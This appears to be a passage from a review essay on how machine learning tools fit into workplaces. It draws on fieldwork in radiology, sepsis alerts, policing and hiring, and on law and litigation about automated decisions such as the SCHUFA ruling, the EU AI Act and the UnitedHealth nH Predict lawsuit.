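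All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. One manager called the tumour outlines "atrocious" because they took in half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. When the managers looked for an explanation, they began to doubt the labels, including their own. They projected one of the hospital's tumour outlines on a screen, found patchy areas in it, and realised they would each have drawn it differently. Radiologists assessing bone age choose between several reference atlases, and they disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same X-ray.

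The managers also learned that experts in the developers' mammography study had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier mammograms, so that people and software would have the same information. Radiologists consider it malpractice to skip the earlier images in ordinary practice. Lebovitz and colleagues describe these experts as the labellers, but they also list biopsies as the source of the labels. The restriction may instead have applied to the radiologists whom the tool was compared with. If so, it casts doubt on the claim that the tool's AUC was 0.11 higher than theirs, but not on the labels.

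Uncertain labels probably don't explain all the disappointing results. Neuroradiologists disagree about the edge of a tumour, but none of them would include the scalp, as the tool did. That error more likely arose because the developers had trained the tool on clean research images, which differ from those a busy hospital produces. For the two breast tools, the hospital's labels were weaker than the developers', which came from biopsies and follow-up. The hospital mostly relied on one radiologist's opinion, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been hers. One manager said that both the mammography tool and the radiologist had often been wrong.

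The study describes the tests mainly through the managers' reactions and reports few measurements, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. It also covers only one hospital and the models of 2019. It does show that careful, medically trained buyers can study accuracy figures for some time before asking what the figures measure.

### What a recorded diagnosis leaves out

Lebovitz and colleagues use the distinction between "know-what" and "know-how" to explain the gap between published and local results. Know-what is knowledge that people can write down, such as the diagnosis in a report. Know-how is the practical skill they use to reach that diagnosis. The distinction goes back to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi, who argued that people can't fully express some of what they know in words.

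Suppose a radiologist sees a faint spot on a mammogram. She compares it with the image from two years ago, asks a colleague to look and decides that another scan in six months will be soon enough. The data set records "benign", but not her hesitation or the follow-up scan that made the decision safe. A model trained on this label treats the case the same as one that every radiologist would have cleared at a glance.

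Professions often judge their members by their know-how as well as by their conclusions. A radiologist sued over a missed cancer can defend herself by showing that she followed accepted practice. A model's AUC doesn't measure anything comparable, because it is based only on the model's conclusions.

But a model doesn't have to work like an expert to be useful. If earlier mammograms help to predict the biopsy result, developers can add them as an input without anyone describing how radiologists use them. The managers' complaint that the ultrasound tool received only two cropped images also concerns missing information, which is often easier to fix than a lack of skill.

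The distinction matters more where nobody learns the right answer. A biopsy can show that a careful reading of a suspected cancer was wrong. But when an expert outlines a brain tumour, the care taken in drawing the edge is nearly all the evidence that the outline is good, and the label doesn't record that care.

### A hiring system meant to do without recruiters

Recruiters have no test like a biopsy to confirm their judgements. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) followed developers for two years as they built a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers hoped to learn from data what makes a good employee, and to get the experts "out the loop". The system was supposed to be independent of recruiters' beliefs, but it also had to be relevant to their hiring work. The developers therefore alternated between excluding the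 recruiters' knowledge and including it, and ended up combining it with machine learning.

*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the process in more detail. It covers a consumer-goods company in Europe that received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places. Applicants played computer games designed to measure traits such as assertiveness, and an algorithm scored how closely their traits matched those of the company's best employees. The two papers probably describe the same project, since van den Broek's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), draws on three years with one vendor and its main client. Their findings may therefore not apply to other companies.

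HR managers supplied 40 people who had top appraisal scores as the algorithm's examples of good employees. Appraisals are usually managers' opinions, so a system intended to avoid human bias had probably absorbed some through its ground truth before it scored any applicants.

Recruiters also brought their own knowledge back in when they used the algorithm day to day. The HR team had planned to reject everyone below a fixed score, for consistency. But recruiters knew that the company could be choosy in Germany, where it had a strong reputation, and not for a British programme that attracted few applicants. The algorithm did not account for this, so they began to set different thresholds for different programmes. They also scored the video interviews themselves because they considered the automated scores unreliable. In another case, a sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own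 intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%.

The recruiters also learned about their own habits from the first round of tests, which suggested that assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the company's top performers were less extraverted than its average employee. HR managers took this as proof of bias and mentioned it at every final selection panel.

They may have been right, but the evidence was weaker than they thought. It came from 40 people who had all passed a selection process that seems to have favoured extraverts. Introverted applicants may have needed to be unusually good at other things to be hired. Introverts would then do well among employees even if introversion was no advantage among applicants in general.

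Months later, the HR team found that assessors had rejected some of the highest-scoring candidates, and that a man in Spain had received an offer although the algorithm would have rejected him. The analytics manager blamed the assessors, and the HR manager questioned the algorithm. The company's records couldn't show who was right, because the rejected candidates never did the job and the man in Spain had declined his offer.

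### Who does the labelling

A data set may need hundreds of thousands of labels, more than senior experts have time to produce. *Decoupled learning among medical trainees and artificial intelligence* reports on nine projects to build models that detect eye diseases, which Spencer followed over 13 months at a Chinese eye hospital from September 2019. Senior doctors taught trainees to recognise the diseases in images. The trainees did the labelling and taught undergraduates to help. They described preparing and labelling the data as a "dirty job".

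After labelling thousands of images, the trainees could do it as accurately as specialists, and so could the models trained on their labels. But the trainees struggled to diagnose the same diseases in patients at the clinic, and most doctors didn't find the models very useful there. Spencer compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

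A simpler explanation for the trainees' difficulty is that those leading the projects were in the AI department instead of doing clinical rotations, so they had less practice with patients. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group to separate the two explanations. Either way, specialist-level accuracy on images was a poor guide to whether someone could do a specialist's job, which a hospital could easily overlook if it checked only its labellers' accuracy.

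Some of the most important choices come before anyone labels an image. In *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, Zając (2024) studied how people create medical data sets, as part of a project to build a chest X-ray tool for Denmark and Kenya. He found that regulation, commercial pressure and differences in what the participants counted as knowledge influenced which data developers could collect and which labels were available. These choices limit what anyone can later do with the data. For example, if there is no label for "too blurred to judge", labellers have to guess, and a tool trained on their answers can't learn to request a better image.

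Developers also merge and redefine labels. Hansen and Quinon (2023), in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning*, discuss a 2017 model that classified skin lesions about as accurately as a dermatologist. It relied on 129,450 images that dermatologists had labelled. The images showed 2,032 types of lesion, some very rare, but the model sorted them into only 757 classes. The model's output doesn't distinguish between diseases in the same class, which may not matter for deciding whether to do a biopsy but could matter for choosing a treatment.

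At the American hospital, managers changed the label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal" before testing the triage tool. This changed how many patients moved up the queue, although the X-rays and the model stayed the same.

### When labels can correct the experts

Experts make many mistakes, and a model trained on outcomes can avoid some of them. This is a reason for developers not to defer to experts more, though these studies might suggest that they should. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that errors affect 10% to 20% of radiological diagnoses, and that American radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram. If a data set labels these missed cancers correctly, a model can learn signs that the radiologists overlooked.

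Whether labels based on later outcomes correct the experts' mistakes depends on how long the developers wait. The mammography tool's labels came from biopsies within 120 days of the mammogram. These can correct a false alarm, because the biopsy shows that the suspicious spot was harmless. They are much worse at correcting a miss, because a woman whose cancer nobody noticed would usually not have a biopsy until the tumour caused symptoms, perhaps a year later. Cancer registries could supply many of the missing labels.

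Disagreement among experts can also be a reason to want a model. If one radiologist puts a child's bone age at ten years and another at eleven, the child's treatment may depend on who was on duty. A model fitted to thousands of readings tends to predict the average reading for similar hands, so random errors largely cancel out, and it can be more accurate than a typical person who labelled its data. It also gives the same answer each time for the same X-ray. But averaging does not remove errors that the readers share. If they all use an atlas that makes today's children look six months too old, the model's estimates will also be six months too high.

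The managers at the American hospital found this argument persuasive. They went ahead with the bone-age and brain-tumour tools largely because their existing methods were so poor, and one manager said almost anything would be an improvement. They also went ahead with the triage tool, since a false alarm would only change the order in which radiologists read the scans. They hesitated over the two breast tools, although these had the best labels of the five. Breast radiologists have an established standard of proof, based on biopsies and long-term follow-up, and the hospital's quick tests had not met it.

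Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that where knowledge is very uncertain, human experts must remain the final judges. That protects patients from a model that has learned bad labels, but it also preserves the disagreements that made the managers want a model. The uncertainty is a reason to doubt both the expert and the model, so deciding which to trust requires evidence independent of both. Such evidence may exist even without a definitive test. A hospital can't easily check exactly where a brain tumour ends, but it can record how much growth the expert and the model each measure, then compare how well the two measurements predict which patients later get worse.

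## Fieldwork on how roles and authority shift around a model

In 2019, radiologists in three departments of one American hospital used software that gave a second opinion. They formed their own view of an image, then clicked to see the software's opinion. A log of those clicks would have shown regular use in every department, but researchers sitting beside the radiologists saw that chest specialists often changed their diagnosis after seeing it, while breast and children's specialists hardly ever did.

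Fieldworkers can notice things that nobody thought to count, such as a phone call, a conversation that no longer takes place, or an employee who opens a recommendation only because the manager expects it. But they can watch only a few people, who may behave differently when observed. Fieldworkers also seldom learn whether the decisions they saw were right.

### Three departments and their second opinions

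*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months and more than 500 hours of observation in these departments, during which the researchers watched radiologists diagnose over 1,000 cases. The hospital is probably the one where they also studied the labels behind five tools, so the two studies are probably not independent.

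Each department had a neural network that gave results without explanations, and in each one radiologists disagreed with those results in most of the cases observed.

| | Chest | Breast | Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find lung nodules | Find and judge abnormalities | Estimate bone age |
| What they could re-examine | Hundreds of CT images, earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, patient records | One hand X-ray and a book of reference images |
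| Doubt before seeing the software's answer | High | High | Fairly low |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated the marked spot | Glanced at it and moved on | Looked at the same X-ray again |
| Changed their diagnosis | Regularly | Seldom | Rarely |

The software marked three spots that one chest radiologist had not reported. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his report. To check a spot, chest radiologists would scroll through the neighbouring images. A white spot that continued from image to image was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly was more likely to be a nodule. The radiologists came to rely on the software for a second look. When it was down one afternoon, a radiologist phoned the technician, put the case aside and waited, then reluctantly reported it without the marks.

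Breast radiologists read images for more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each. They dismissed most of the software's marks as scars or harmless calcium deposits that they had already considered. They also refused to drop a suspicion just because the software had not marked it. Lebovitz and colleagues count this as a failure to engage with the tool, but D'Orsi advised radiologists to use computer-aided detection (CAD) in exactly this way.

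In the children's department, the software gave bone ages in years and months, while the reference book had one image for each year. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between eight and nine, but the software's estimate was nearly ten. She rechecked the X-ray and the book, found nothing new in either, and kept her own estimate.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how far the software could settle the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much else there was to look at. Three departments are too few to separate these reasons, and the chest software may simply have been better than the other two tools. Still, the comparison suggests that experts need both time and some further evidence to use an unexplained answer, since the breast radiologists had plenty of images but no time, and the children's radiologists had almost nothing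 more to check.

The researchers had no long-term outcomes, so nobody knows which department was right. The chest radiologists' revisions may have made their diagnoses better or worse, and the breast radiologists may have lost little by ignoring their software. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back about a spot that the software had not marked. A second radiologist judged it benign after further images, but that was also an opinion.

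Using the software took extra time in all three departments, including on easy cases. If a hospital bought such a tool to speed up reading and gave its chest radiologists less time per scan, they might not have time for the checking that made the tool useful to them.

### The nurses who phoned about sepsis

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had nurses relay a model's warnings to doctors. The deep-learning system, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Every hour it estimated each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier alert system had sent more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of them. The hospital therefore gave the new app to its rapid response nurses, who worked in another part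 of the building. They watched the scores on an iPad and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient, about anyone at high risk.

About one in five flags at the "high risk" threshold was correct, so a nurse who read out every flag would usually have raised a false alarm with a busy doctor she had never met. Nurses began to open the patient's full record before phoning so that they could answer questions. The design team had not planned this step, but it was part of the standard procedure by the time Sandhu (2020) described the system in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

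Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses had learned to discuss several patients in one call and to avoid phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking if it was a good time, or showed that they had read the record by mentioning a test the doctor had already ordered. Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* recounts that head nurses also held pizza parties to win their colleagues over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years and called such efforts "repair work". Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of their report, argues that this work is often hidden and undervalued.

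The nurses' caution may also have delayed treatment for some patients. Nurses sometimes waited for more test results before phoning because they did not feel confident with so little information. By then, the physician might be resuscitating somebody and out of reach for another hour or two. At Duke, the average time from admission to sepsis was only about two hours, so these delays could use up much of the early warning. Neither Sendak's team nor Sandhu measured how often that happened.

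Hospital staff told Hao that deaths from sepsis had fallen dramatically, but this was anecdotal. Even if deaths did fall, the model may not have caused the whole decline. Royer (2020) reports in *Repairing Innovation* that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped just by keeping sepsis on physicians' minds. Nurses could have tested this by phoning about some patients they had picked from the records without seeing a score.

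Nurses thought more highly of the model than physicians did, perhaps partly because the two groups saw different patients. One nurse said many of the emergency patients who later reached her unit had appeared on the app. One physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call about them. Another said that whenever he ordered a blood culture, the phone rang an hour later. If so, the score partly reflected the doctor's suspicion, as Epic's sepsis model may also do. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design the program, and several of the study's authors were named inventors of the model, which may have made the findings more favourable.

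Under the arrangement, a nurse could ring a senior doctor in another department to ask whether he had missed something. Nurses do not normally do this, and one told the researchers that she could hardly believe the plan. But the hospital expressly barred the nurses from diagnosing or treating sepsis, and one told Sandhu that if a physician wasn't worried, she did not argue. Royer therefore goes too far in describing the change as a reversal of the hierarchy, in which nurses became responsible for diagnosis calls.

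Doctors sometimes asked Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse, why the model had flagged a patient. She admits in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she could tell them what was in the patient's record, but not what had raised the score.

Other conversations became less frequent. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites Elish and Watkins's finding that the tool removed the need for some face-to-face discussion when staff diagnosed sepsis. The call reached only the attending physician, who then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass on the message. One physician told Sandhu that this would be a burden in a busy department.

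Many of the nurses enjoyed the new role. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on her own unit, though it isn't clear from the interviews who did that work while she watched the app. The hospital used Sandhu's findings to drop some calls, so nurses no longer had to phone a physician who had already ruled out sepsis or begun treating it.

### Officers who replaced the prediction

Intelligence officers in the Dutch police went further than Duke's nurses, who added information to the model's output but left the decision to somebody else. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) followed the police for 31 months as the force introduced a machine-learning system to predict crime (*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*). The officers' job was to pass its predictions on to police managers, who could not see how the system had produced them.

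At first the officers acted as messengers. When managers wanted to know what a prediction meant, the officers became interpreters and explained it from their own knowledge of local crime. They could not see inside the system either, so they could explain why a burglary was plausible in a given street, but not why the model had predicted one. In the end they acted as curators and substituted their own judgement for the model's predictions, and the managers had no way to tell.

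This could be an improvement, since the officers knew things that the model did not, but it would invalidate most evaluations of the model. Suppose the model highlights ten areas, and an officer forwards four of them to managers and adds two of his own. If burglaries fall in those six areas, the police will credit the model, though the officer may be responsible. If burglaries rise, they might retrain a model whose advice they only partly followed. Nobody could detect the problem from a log of the model's predictions without comparing it with what the managers received.

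The police had introduced the system partly to rely less on individual officers' hunches, but the officers gained influence because they had to interpret its predictions when the developers weren't there to do so.

### Sales staff who pretended to comply

A person who dislikes a model can also pretend to use it. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes a telecommunications company where data scientists introduced a model to predict what business customers would want. The account managers who sold to these customers relied on personal relationships and thought the model missed what mattered. They kept working much as before while appearing to use the model, and did not object openly.

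Pretending to use the model protected the account managers for a while, but it also helped the data scientists. When staff appear to work with a model and sales hold up, managers have little reason to suspect that the old method is still producing the sales. The company came to treat data analysis as the proper way to know a customer, and the account managers' kind of knowledge lost its standing. They could not show where the model was wrong without admitting that they had ignored it.

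The breast radiologists also ignored their software but suffered no such loss. They ignored it openly, and the hospital regarded the software as an aid to their judgement. The account managers had no comparable protection, and the data scientists were offering their employer another way to do the same job.

### Jurisdiction

The sociologist Andrew Abbott offers a way to compare these cases in *The System of Professions* (1988). He calls an occupation's recognised claim to deal with a kind of problem its jurisdiction, as doctors deal with illness and accountants with company accounts. Occupations compete for jurisdiction in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Legal claims are clear and change slowly, but in the workplace people often do each other's jobs, whatever the official rules. Abbott also divides professional work into diagnosis (working out what kind of problem it is),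 inference (reasoning from diagnosis to treatment when the link isn't obvious) and treatment (acting on the problem).

At Duke, the nurses and the model took over a small part of diagnosis, identifying who might have sepsis, and physicians kept the rest. Abbott would call this a subordinate jurisdiction, the position nursing has long held in relation to medicine. The radiologists kept their whole jurisdiction, including the right to ignore the software. In the Dutch police, nobody had an established claim to interpret a crime model, so the officers could take that work without displacing anyone. The account managers had the weakest position because their claim depended entirely on their employer's belief that they knew their customers best.

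Law and accountancy firms have some work of each kind. Company law allows only licensed auditors to sign audits, and courts mostly allow only lawyers to speak for clients. A model that reads contracts or checks invoices can't take over these rights, but it can change who does the preparatory work. If it sorts 100,000 documents by likely relevance, the firm needs fewer junior lawyers to read them and more people who can test how well it sorts. Like the Duke nurses, these people might influence what senior lawyers see without having any right to decide the case.

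However, much of what such firms sell has no legal protection. Anyone may advise a company on how to cut its costs. Abbott's theory suggests that these advisers are more like the account managers, and that their clients or employers could come to prefer a data scientist's way of answering the question. This is a prediction, and the outcome may well differ between firms.

People outside the professions can also take on new intermediary work. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a German car maker's project to predict when equipment in its chassis division would break down. Besides doing technical checks, plant operators had to find the resources for repairs, negotiate when to do them, and consult other experts about what had caused a warning. These discussions helped the company improve the system but made it harder for others to see how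 decisions were made. The account is based on company documents and only four interviews, from research published in 2020.

### Eleven problems and three ways they arise

This section covers a few hand-picked cases, in which common themes are easy to find. The framework by Reinmund and colleagues offers a partial check. They spent over 100 hours observing an English programme to prevent falls among older people, and conducted 53 interviews there. They then reviewed 22 long-running studies of tools in use and held workshops with 15 health and social care practitioners. From this work they derived eleven problems that occur when a machine learning system doesn't fit the work around it. The last column of the table compares their list with the cases in this section.

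| Problem | What happens | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| *Gathering data* | | |
| Data inconsistencies | Inputs change in format, unit or meaning | Not reported |
| Poor environmental conditions | The workplace spoils the inputs, as when staff photograph eyes in a bright room | Not reported |
| Data restrictions | Law or ethics keeps useful data out of the model | Not reported |
| *Interpreting the output* | | |
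| Hidden predictors | Staff know something that the model doesn't | Duke, police, sales |
| Mismatched objectives | The model predicts something other than what staff need to decide | Duke, where physicians wanted to hear about cases they had missed |
| Decision point disconnect | The output doesn't reach the right person in time | Duke, when physicians couldn't come to the phone |
| *Acting on it* | | |
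| Insufficient causal information | Staff want to know what would help, but the model only predicts | Not reported |
| Value conflicts | The tool exposes a disagreement about what matters | Duke, where managers gave sepsis more priority than many physicians did |
| *Throughout* | | |
| Disrupted workflows | Established ways of communicating change | Duke |
| Limited understanding | Staff can't tell how the model reached its output | Radiology, Duke, police |
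| Additional labour | Somebody has to do work that did not exist before | Radiology, Duke, police, car maker |

Additional labour is the most widespread problem, followed by hidden predictors and limited understanding. However, Reinmund and colleagues used the radiology study as their example of limited understanding and Elish and Watkins's report as their example of disrupted workflows, so those two matches are not evidence for their framework. The police and car maker studies are better evidence because the framework covers only health and social care.

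None of the data problems appeared in these cases, probably because the researchers were watching how people responded to the output. In Allegheny County, people checked the system's inputs and found that database queries had wrongly returned zeros. Someone who had only sat beside the call workers might never have suspected this.

Reinmund and colleagues describe three ways in which such problems arise. The first is negotiation over the design. If managers choose what the model will predict, they may choose something that matters to their budget, such as long-term costs, when frontline staff need to know who is in danger today. The choice is built into the software, and staff who weren't involved in making it can't easily undo it.

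Problems also arise from technical limits that consultation would not remove. People in the falls programme tried to work out which services to offer a person from the factors that had most influenced that person's score. But a factor such as age can predict a fall even though no one can change it. As in the radiotherapy example, a prediction of risk doesn't show what would help.

In other cases, staff use the tool differently from how its designers expected. The police officers who replaced predictions did this, as did the Duke nurses who read the full record before phoning. The framework treats such departures as a source of problems, but the nurses' change made the tool more useful. A manager who enforced the original procedure would have prevented that improvement.

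Knowing how a problem arose should help in choosing a remedy, though often more than one process is involved. A Duke nurse who delayed her call was departing from the procedure, but she did so because the model gave no reasons, which was a technical limit, and because the hospital had decided that somebody who couldn't see the patient should make the call. Training her to phone sooner would address only the departure from procedure. Reinmund and colleagues call this part of their framework provisional. It also lists only problems, so it can't show how often tools cause none.

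### Language models at work

Most of this fieldwork concerns models that produced a score, a mark or a number. A language model can also write a reason for its answer. If Sepsis Watch had done so, Sarro could have answered doctors who asked why, but she might have passed on a plausible explanation that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. The Dutch officers' explanations had the same defect. Language models can also remove the go-between, as at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, where warnings went straight to the clinician's screen. The clinician then has to do any checks a nurse would have done before phoning.

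Close studies of language models at work are still rare, since a researcher may need several years to observe an organisation and publish the results. *Novice Risk Work* (Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing authority. It draws on interviews in the summer of 2023 with 78 junior management consultants who had just used GPT-4 in an experiment. Firms often expect junior staff to teach their seniors about new technology. These consultants suggested ways to reassure a worried senior colleague, but many of their suggestions rested on a shallow understanding of what the model could do. They tended to suggest changing how people on a project worked, and paid less attention to how the firm set up the system. The interviews took place soon after the consultants first used the model for such a task, and people with two more years of practice might give better advice.

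Journalists have reported similar shifts in health care. According to Scientific American, nurses have seen imperfect products become policy and then had to deal with the consequences. The magazine also describes a pilot project in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. Physicians' associations have opposed the removal of human oversight. In Abbott's terms, this is a dispute over jurisdiction in law, which none of the older tools threatened, because a doctor at Duke and in the radiology departments still had to make every decision.

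### From one workplace to others

A study of one workplace can establish that something happens, but not how often. The police study shows that managers may not receive what the model predicted, but not that most intelligence officers replace their models' predictions.

Organisations that let researchers watch them for months are also unlikely to be typical. The radiology study took place in a well-funded teaching hospital with leading specialists. Lebovitz and colleagues expect that more staff would accept or ignore a tool without much thought in hospitals with fewer resources. That seems plausible, since checking takes time, but they did not study such a hospital.

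Duke is an even more unusual case. Its clinicians chose the problem, its staff built the model from local patients' records, and the developers kept a large monitor in their office to track the model's performance. Before the launch, *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) quoted a project leader who said that using the tool in another hospital, or elsewhere in the same one, would require more work to check that it still performed well. The nurses' role would probably need to be re-examined in a new setting too. A hospital that bought a similar model from a vendor might have no rapid response nurses to spare, or its nurses might already know the emergency physicians and need less tact.

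Comparisons within one organisation are more informative in some ways. The three radiology departments had the same employer and legal system, so neither can explain why they used their software differently. A finding also becomes more credible when it appears in very different settings. Nurses, police officers and factory operators all ended up doing unplanned work to connect a model with the people who acted on it. But researchers may have chosen these sites because something interesting was happening there, and they had less reason to write about tools that fitted in without trouble.

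Sandhu recommends following up the interviews with larger surveys. Researchers could ask 200 hospitals how often nurses read the full record before passing on an alert, how long they wait, and whether doctors ever hear about patients the model did not flag. The designers of Sepsis Watch would not have thought to ask the first question, because they did not know that nurses would need to read the full record.

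## Laws, lawsuits and liability: who counts as having decided

A bank employee may sign the letter refusing a loan when a score from another company had already determined the outcome. Legal duties mostly fall on whoever made the decision. If that always means the person who signed, a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having somebody sign. If it means whatever determined the outcome, judges have to work out how much difference the model made, which researchers often can't do even with much better records.

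### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

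The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the bank makes a decision, the article does not apply to SCHUFA. It may not apply to the bank either if an employee considers anything besides the score.

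The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and its effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, made by SCHUFA. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, which knew how the score arose, would have had no duty to explain it, and a bank with that duty generally wouldn't have the information.

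The court also read Article 22 as a ban, which a company can break even if nobody complains. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In each case, the person affected must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her side and contest the result.

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). German courts have since disagreed about how to prove such use. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, partly because lenders pay for it, and awarded the claimant €3,000, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. SCHUFA said it would appeal. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg have instead required specific evidence that the score determined the particular refusal. A Munich ruling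 summarised in Bayern.Recht's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) required proof that another company's decision rested decisively and exclusively on the score, which seems stricter than the "draws strongly" test.

A rejected applicant can hardly supply such proof, because the bank has the files. Even the bank's refusal rate for low scorers is weak evidence, since the bank might have refused many of them because of their income anyway. A better test compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as Stevenson and Doleac did with offenders in Virginia. These two groups are nearly alike apart from the score, so if a bank approves 85% of those just above the cutoff and 10% of those just below, the score must account for most of the difference. The bank could run this test on its own records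 in an afternoon.

The Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA must give consumers individual explanations. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors and weights produced one consumer's score of 85.96%.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it so it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states no longer includes this change.

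### Two laws that require a human

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes software for recruitment and credit scoring and some software for police and courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, neither article requires a person to approve every result.

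Article 14 also names automation bias. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. Awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. The article's warning also covers only excessive reliance. The chest X-ray experiment found too little reliance, and a hospital that trained its radiologists to distrust the software could make that worse.

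These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Under the original Act, those products included many medical devices.

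California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies who may decide when health insurers use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software also may not base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

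The restriction covers denials but not approvals, so an insurer can still let software approve requests automatically. That seems sensible, because a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial can leave the patient without treatment. But the restriction is hard to enforce. A physician who signs a model's denial after ten seconds has hardly considered the patient's history, but to show that she broke the law, a regulator would need a record of what she opened and for how long.

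### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The best-known lawsuit about this concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, is a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

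The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They and other families say that nH Predict made such decisions in place of doctors. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but it rejects nearly all of the families' account. A spokesperson quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, said that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

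Most of the original claims are gone because the judge ruled that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims. Federal law might also displace SB 1120 if Californians with this kind of Medicare plan tried to rely on it. The surviving claims rest on contract documents in which UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota explained in its 9 March order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026) that these claims depend on whether the company kept to that statement.

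| Disputed point | Plaintiffs or press | UnitedHealth | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict make coverage decisions? | Yes, in place of physicians | No, it is a guide | Left for later |
| Did managers hold staff to the predicted days? | Yes, to within 1% | General denial of the complaint | Ordered the company to hand over documents on evaluation, pay and discipline |
| How often were denials wrong? | About 90% of the time | General denial of the complaint | No finding |

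The news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

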